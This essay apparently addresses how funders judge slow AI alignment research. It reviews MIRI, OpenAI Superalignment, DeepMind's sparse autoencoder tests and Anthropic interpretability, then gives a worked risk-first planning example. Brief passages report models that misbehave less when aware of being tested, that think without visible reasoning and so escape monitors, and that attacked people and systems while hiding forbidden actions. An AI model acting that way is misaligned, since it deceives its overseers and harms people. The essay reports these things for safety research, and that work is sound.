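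Broader agendas, such as learning to supervise smarter systems, understand neural networks or find hidden flaws, have at best leading indicators. Researchers can test these indicators on failures by planting flaws, but they have no confirmed success to test them on, because nobody has yet aligned a system much smarter than people. They can still check whether an improvement carries over to new data, larger models and audits not used in training. Results that keep carrying over are better evidence of progress than a higher score on a single test.

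Some theoretical agendas have no measurable fraction complete and no tested leading indicator. One example is agent foundations, which studies what it means for any system to have goals and make decisions. Its researchers might need an idea that nobody has had yet. They can rule out approaches, as computer scientists have ruled out three approaches to P versus NP, but they don't know how many remain. Funders have to rely on expert judgement of partial results and on how much effort people have already put in.

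## How have alignment agendas with little to show been judged?

Between 2020 and 2026, four organisations cut back, ended or redirected well-known alignment agendas that were still far from their goals. Google DeepMind did so mainly because its method had performed worse than a simpler one in a test. The other decisions had more to do with short deadlines, lost staff or urgent problems elsewhere, so they give less evidence about whether the research could have worked.

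### MIRI's search for new foundations

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, turned to alignment around 2003. From 2013 it concentrated on agent foundations, and in 2017 it added a second programme, in which engineers wrote software to test theoretical ideas. MIRI's *2018 Update*, published under the name of the researcher Nate Soares, describes the second programme's most ambitious aim as finding an alternative to modern AI's training methods, designed from the start to be transparent and easy to align.

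Both programmes aimed at what MIRI calls deconfusion, meaning the ability to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. The best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about infinity, for example, but students can now learn to reason about it correctly. MIRI hoped to reach a similar understanding of alignment before anyone built artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system as smart as any person. It did not say when it expected that to happen.

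Soares warned readers to expect little visible output. For now, they would have to judge the work mostly by abstract arguments, "supported only weakly" by demonstrations. MIRI also kept technical details private. Its staff expected to move faster than before because excellent engineers could now contribute, whereas the older research had needed an unusual kind of mathematician. They were also encouraged that new lines of inquiry kept opening up and separate strands kept connecting. But a programme that is going nowhere can also keep opening new lines of inquiry, so these signs did little to show whether the work was succeeding.

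In December 2019 MIRI reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the newer programme had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. This was partly because the work was moving too slowly, given how soon AGI might arrive. Soares could not tell whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the problem or a flaw in the theory. Those explanations call for different responses. Some staff stayed on to try to rescue the work.

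Agent foundations outlasted the newer programme by more than three years. In January 2024, MIRI (2024) announced that it would now prioritise policy and public communication, because it thought alignment researchers were very unlikely to succeed in time. Most of its researchers had estimated the time until AGI in a poll the previous autumn, and their median estimate was nine years. The agent foundations team left at the end of June 2024 to work independently. MIRI explained that Soares and Yudkowsky had grown pessimistic about such work "yielding significant results within the relevant timeframes".

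The deadline was only part of the explanation. One reader asked why an organisation campaigning for a halt to AI development would drop research that could use the time a halt would provide. A commenter from MIRI replied that its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations in particular. Another employee, giving a personal view in a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time", because many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency. This influence on other researchers is a real result, but it falls well short of what MIRI had hoped to give the developers of AGI.

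### OpenAI's four-year plan

OpenAI's Superalignment team had a deadline and a planned course of progress. *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) set the goal of solving the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, AI much smarter than people, within four years. A solution would count only if the evidence convinced other researchers in machine learning and safety. OpenAI promised the effort 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over the four years.

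OpenAI's Superalignment team planned to build an AI roughly as good as a human alignment researcher, then use it to solve the rest of the alignment problem. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, described what being on schedule would look like in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023). By mid-2025, the team would have a good idea of how to make the automated researcher trustworthy, leaving mostly engineering. By mid-2026, it would have nearly finished building the researcher, if AI was capable enough by then, which would leave about a year to work on aligning superintelligence.

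On this schedule, the team could have made almost no progress on the final goal for three of the four years and still have been on time. Leike expected progress to speed up late because each task the AI took over would free people to work on the remaining ones. The 2025 milestone would have let outsiders spot a failure two years before the deadline. Leike said that if the team missed the deadline, it would have to tell the public.

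OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, just over a fifth of the way through the four years and about a year before the first milestone. Sutskever and Leike had resigned that week, and OpenAI moved the remaining 25 or so people to other work. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites half a dozen anonymous sources who said that the team never received anything close to the promised share and that OpenAI's leaders routinely refused its requests for extra computing power. Leike wrote publicly that his team had struggled for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

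The promise of computing power came with no schedule. One source told Kahn that the team never learned whether it would get either equal amounts each year, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and most of the rest in the fourth. Under the second arrangement, the team would have been on schedule even with almost no extra computing power in its first year.

After the resignations, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman wrote that safety work needed tight feedback and rigorous testing. According to Kahn, this meant more testing of models already in development and less theoretical work on future ones. In December 2023 the team had published its experiments on weak models supervising stronger ones, but nobody suggested that it was closed because of poor results. The closure is therefore almost no evidence about whether Leike's plan would have worked, but it shows that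 a plan can depend on computing power and senior allies as much as on the research.

### Google DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that represents the activity inside a larger network as a combination of a few features from a very long list. Researchers hope each feature corresponds to a concept people would recognise, such as Canada or sarcasm. The method seemed to be making rapid progress. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, says researchers have extracted more than 34 million interpretable features from one model, Claude 3 Sonnet.

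Google DeepMind's interpretability team judged sparse autoencoders by comparing them with another method rather than by setting a deadline. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that sparse autoencoders were worse than *linear probes* at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike those used in training. Linear probes are a much simpler method that learns from labelled examples how to weight a network's internal signals. Partly because of this result, the team reduced its fundamental research on sparse autoencoders "for the moment".

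Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) had a similar experience. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, they tried sparse autoencoders on several tasks where they expected them to help, such as spotting poor-quality data, and matched the results with simple alternatives. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they admit that promising results misled them at first. They had wanted the autoencoders to do better, but the advantage disappeared each time they tried hard to find a strong alternative.

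A later experiment suggests how the usual measure of progress could mislead. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four leading designs on artificial data whose true features were known. Three reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation in the data but found only 7 to 9 per cent of the features. Someone who tracked only the first figure would have thought the work nearly three-quarters done, though more than nine-tenths of the features were still missing.

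The method still has defenders. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, by Peng, Movva and colleagues, argues that the failures came from using the method to act on known concepts, and that it is especially good at discovering new ones. Google DeepMind's test does not contradict this, because harmful intent is a known concept. Auditors looking for flaws that nobody has thought of would need this kind of discovery. Anthropic researchers are still developing the method, and Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) calls it a valuable tool.

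Google DeepMind's team made a broader change during 2025, described by Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team gave up the ambitious aim of reverse-engineering networks to work directly on safety problems and measure progress by experiment. The paper's main example comes from Anthropic, where Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misbehaviour on existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to zero. Researchers there altered the model's internal activity to make it less aware of being tested, which helped them audit it before release and did not require a full explanation of the network. Nanda and colleagues believe the pragmatic approach has already proved more promising than ambitious reverse-engineering.

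### Anthropic's goal for 2027

According to Longterm Wiki, Anthropic aims to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The same site estimates that researchers understand less than 5 per cent of what the leading models compute. That estimate measures understanding rather than the share of problems researchers can detect, so it isn't the fraction of the goal completed. An auditor might detect most problems in a network while understanding little of it, just as a doctor can detect most cases of a disease without understanding most of the body. The goal is also hard to check, because nobody can count the undiscovered problems.

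*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) announced a change similar to Google DeepMind's. Anthropic's interpretability team had mainly pursued a long-term agenda of fully understanding networks by breaking them into interpretable parts. Over the past year it has moved towards work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and towards studying models at other levels of detail.

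Lindsey gives several reasons for the change. Safety researchers often monitor a model by reading its written reasoning, but newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. AI systems have also attacked real people and computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, so companies need to find out what the models were "thinking" at the time.

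These reasons would apply whether the older agenda was succeeding or failing, so the change of priorities is weak evidence about its prospects. The change also doesn't mean that Anthropic has given up on the 2027 goal, since monitoring models for misbehaviour they do not put into words is probably a more direct route to that goal than completely explaining a network. However, if "by 2027" strictly means before the year begins, less than a month remains.

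### What the decisions were based on

The table compares the four cases on the points that matter most for interpreting a slow start.

| Agenda | Was low early output expected? | Did a leading indicator move? | Could progress have sped up? | Main basis for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's research | Yes, but without dates | Only in the staff's own judgement | Staff hoped so, by hiring engineers | Slow progress against a short deadline |
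| Superalignment | Yes, with dates for each stage | Too early to tell | Yes, if AI could do most of the research | Resignations, disputes over computing and a new strategy |
| Sparse autoencoders | Researchers already hoped for practical uses | Yes, but misleadingly | Unclear | Worse results than a simpler method |
| Anthropic's full explanation of networks | Yes, as a long-term agenda | Yes, including some practical uses | Possibly, with AI doing the analysis | More urgent safety work |

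These four cases cannot provide a base rate of failure for slow alignment agendas. They are well known partly because a large organisation publicly changed its mind, so they leave out agendas that continued quietly. The four also do not all count as failed research, because an organisation can stop an agenda for other reasons, such as OpenAI's staffing crisis.

### How long to wait

People who favour patience argue that hardly anyone has tried. A reader commenting on MIRI's 2024 announcement estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed original approaches to the core of alignment, and that many of them shared the same assumptions. A shared assumption also held back physicists in the late 1800s, who spent decades looking for the ether, a substance they thought filled space, because they were committed to the idea of absolute rest. Progress seemed impossible until Einstein abandoned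 that idea. The reader thought that researchers with more varied assumptions could solve technical alignment within ten years, perhaps much sooner.

The reader's examples of sudden progress, Einstein, Newton and Darwin, are all famous successes, so they do not show how often a long period of confusion ends in a breakthrough. The point about how few people have worked on the problem is stronger, because 20 people working for ten years is only 200 person-years.

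Others reply that good research can still arrive too late. MIRI (2024) wrote that progress on alignment "has gone far too slowly to prevent disaster". If a funder gives AGI an 80 per cent chance of arriving within 15 years, an agenda that is certain to succeed, but only after 15 years, has a 20 per cent chance of being ready in time. The result depends heavily on the forecast. One researcher in MIRI's own poll estimated that AGI would take 52 years, and that person could reasonably be far more patient than a colleague who expected it within five.

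MIRI is trying to postpone the deadline for alignment research by persuading governments to halt progress towards AI that is smarter than people. If that worked, slow research would become more valuable. Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, disagreed with the decision to put policy and communication ahead of research. She thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term, and wanted more of it to be empirical and useful to regulators.

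A third view is that AI will soon do most of the research, so past speed is a poor guide. Suppose an agenda is 1 per cent complete after three years of work. At that rate, the rest would take 297 years. If AI could instantly do 90 per cent of every task, the remaining work would take people about 30 years, and if AI could do 99 per cent, it would take them about three. The agenda's prospects depend almost entirely on how much work would be left for people.

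Leike told Filan that automation should help alignment more than it helps the race to build stronger AI, because far fewer people work on alignment. That is right if both fields gain a similar number of automated researchers, but not if both become ten times faster. The number of automated researchers a team can run depends on its computing power, which the Superalignment team reportedly could not get.

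Evidence from 2026 supports part of Leike's view. Anthropic's AI agents beat human researchers within days on the measure of weak supervision, but METR's staff found no use for the evaluations that models designed. Research that a computer can score has therefore become much faster, but there is little sign yet of a similar speedup in research that depends on judgement.

Agent foundations requires both stating the problem precisely and proving theorems about it. Much of the work is mathematics, where AI has improved very quickly, and one reader of MIRI's June 2024 newsletter wanted agent foundations theory to be ready for a period of AI-assisted research. But Soares wrote in 2018 that stating the problem precisely was a large part of the work, and that MIRI was still confused about how to do it. Even an AI that could prove any theorem would be of limited use while researchers don't know which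 theorem they need.

Researchers can also excuse any slow agenda by saying they expect AI to speed it up. To prevent this, a team could name the tasks it expects AI to take over, then ask current models to reproduce one of its recent results without seeing the answer. If the models get no closer to succeeding from one year to the next, the speedup is not coming on time.

### Looking for failure first

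The statistician Jacob Steinhardt proposed a way to avoid spending years on an agenda before learning that it cannot work. *Research as a stochastic decision process* (Steinhardt, 2018) considers projects in which several uncertain steps must all succeed. Many researchers begin with the easiest step, and that work is wasted if the hardest step proves impossible. Steinhardt advises starting with whichever step provides the most information per unit of time.

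Suppose one step takes 30 minutes and has a 90 per cent chance of success, while another takes four hours and has a 40 per cent chance. If the short step comes first, it has a 10 per cent chance of failing and making the four-hour step unnecessary, which saves 24 minutes on average. If the long step comes first, it has a 60 per cent chance of failing and making the 30-minute step unnecessary, which saves 18 minutes on average. The short step should therefore come first, even though it is much less likely to fail.

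This calculation assumes that a failure appears only at the end of a step. If it is equally likely to appear at any moment during the work, the failure rate of a step that takes time t and succeeds with probability p is −ln(p)/t. The rate is 0.21 an hour for the short step and 0.23 for the long one, so the long step should now come first, by a narrow margin. Steinhardt thinks both assumptions are probably somewhat wrong in practice and uses rough categories rather than exact probabilities in his own work.

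Researchers can often test a step with little effort before carrying it out. Before preparing a huge dataset, they can download a few thousand examples and look for problems. If one of a system's three parts is hard to build, they can temporarily replace it with a stand-in, for instance one that looks up the right answers. If the system still fails, building the real part won't fix it.

Steinhardt also warns against concluding too much from a failed experiment, because one experiment usually tests only one of many versions of an idea. Researchers should find out why it failed and whether other versions would fail for the same reason. MIRI did not have that information in 2020, when Soares could not say whether the execution, the problem or the theory was to blame.

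Most of the evidence that the method works is personal experience. Steinhardt made little progress for over a year before adopting it, then finished a project every four months on average, but he had also made other changes.

### A worked example

Some alignment work already has the milestones this method needs. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. It set a target date of 1 January 2027 and said it had moderate confidence of success. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met the goal on 6 October, almost three months early. Anthropic judged its own success, but it had published the comparison, the date and its confidence beforehand.

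A hypothetical team wants to build a tool for finding hidden flaws in AI models. It will have funding from January 2027 to the end of 2030, and its final product will include a public set of 50 models with planted flaws. The team can do the agenda's four steps in any order by borrowing a few models for the early tests. The probabilities are invented and assume that each step succeeds or fails independently of the others.

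| Step | Time | Chance of success | Chance of failure per month of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat a linear probe on small models | 6 months | 50% | 8.3% |
| Repeat the result on a much larger model | 12 months | 60% | 3.3% |
| Find flaws that outsiders have planted | 12 months | 70% | 2.5% |
| Build the 50 models | 18 months | 95% | 0.3% |

The chance that all four steps succeed is 20 per cent in any order. The next table compares doing them in the order above with starting from the one most likely to succeed, for a team that has passed every test so far.

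| End of | Riskiest first: models built | Riskiest first: chance of success | Easiest first: models built | Easiest first: chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | 0 | 20% | 0 | 20% |
| June 2027 | 0 | 40% | 17 | 20% |
| June 2028 | 0 | 67% | 50 | 21% |
| June 2029 | 0 | 95% | 50 | 30% |
| June 2030 | 33 | 95% | 50 | 50% |
| December 2030 | 50 | 100% | 50 | 100% |

Halfway through, at the end of 2028, the team that began with the riskiest step has built none of the 50 models and has a 67 per cent chance of success. The team that began with the easiest step has built all 50 and has a 21 per cent chance. A funder who looked only at the number of models would close the project that is more likely to succeed.

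The order also affects the cost. If work stops at the first failure, the riskiest-first plan lasts 19 months on average and the easiest-first plan lasts 40. Each success therefore costs 97 months of the team's funding under the riskiest-first plan and 199 under the easiest-first plan, so a result worth 150 months of funding would justify only the riskiest-first plan.

The team can decide where to begin without accurate probabilities. Even if the 50 models were impossible to build, that step would have a failure chance of only 5.6 per cent per month, so the comparison with the linear probe should still come first. The researchers who tested sparse autoencoders learned the value of that comparison after promising results had misled them.

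A missed milestone need not end the agenda. Suppose the team writes down in advance that it has an 80 per cent chance of showing by June 2027 that its method is better than a probe, if it is better, and that a worse method has a 10 per cent chance of looking better by luck. A miss would lower the chance that the method is better from 50 to 18 per cent, and the agenda's overall chance of success from 20 to 7 per cent. The funder might pay for another attempt if the team could explain what went wrong and what it would change, but not simply because research takes time.

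MIRI could not have drawn up such a table in 2017, because working out the steps was part of the research. But it could have shown its ideas to outside researchers by an agreed date and checked whether they could then solve a problem they had previously failed to solve. This test would have relied on Soares's 2018 argument that deconfusion can pass from one person to another, as it did when mathematicians taught students about infinity. MIRI's decision to keep the work private made the test very hard to run.
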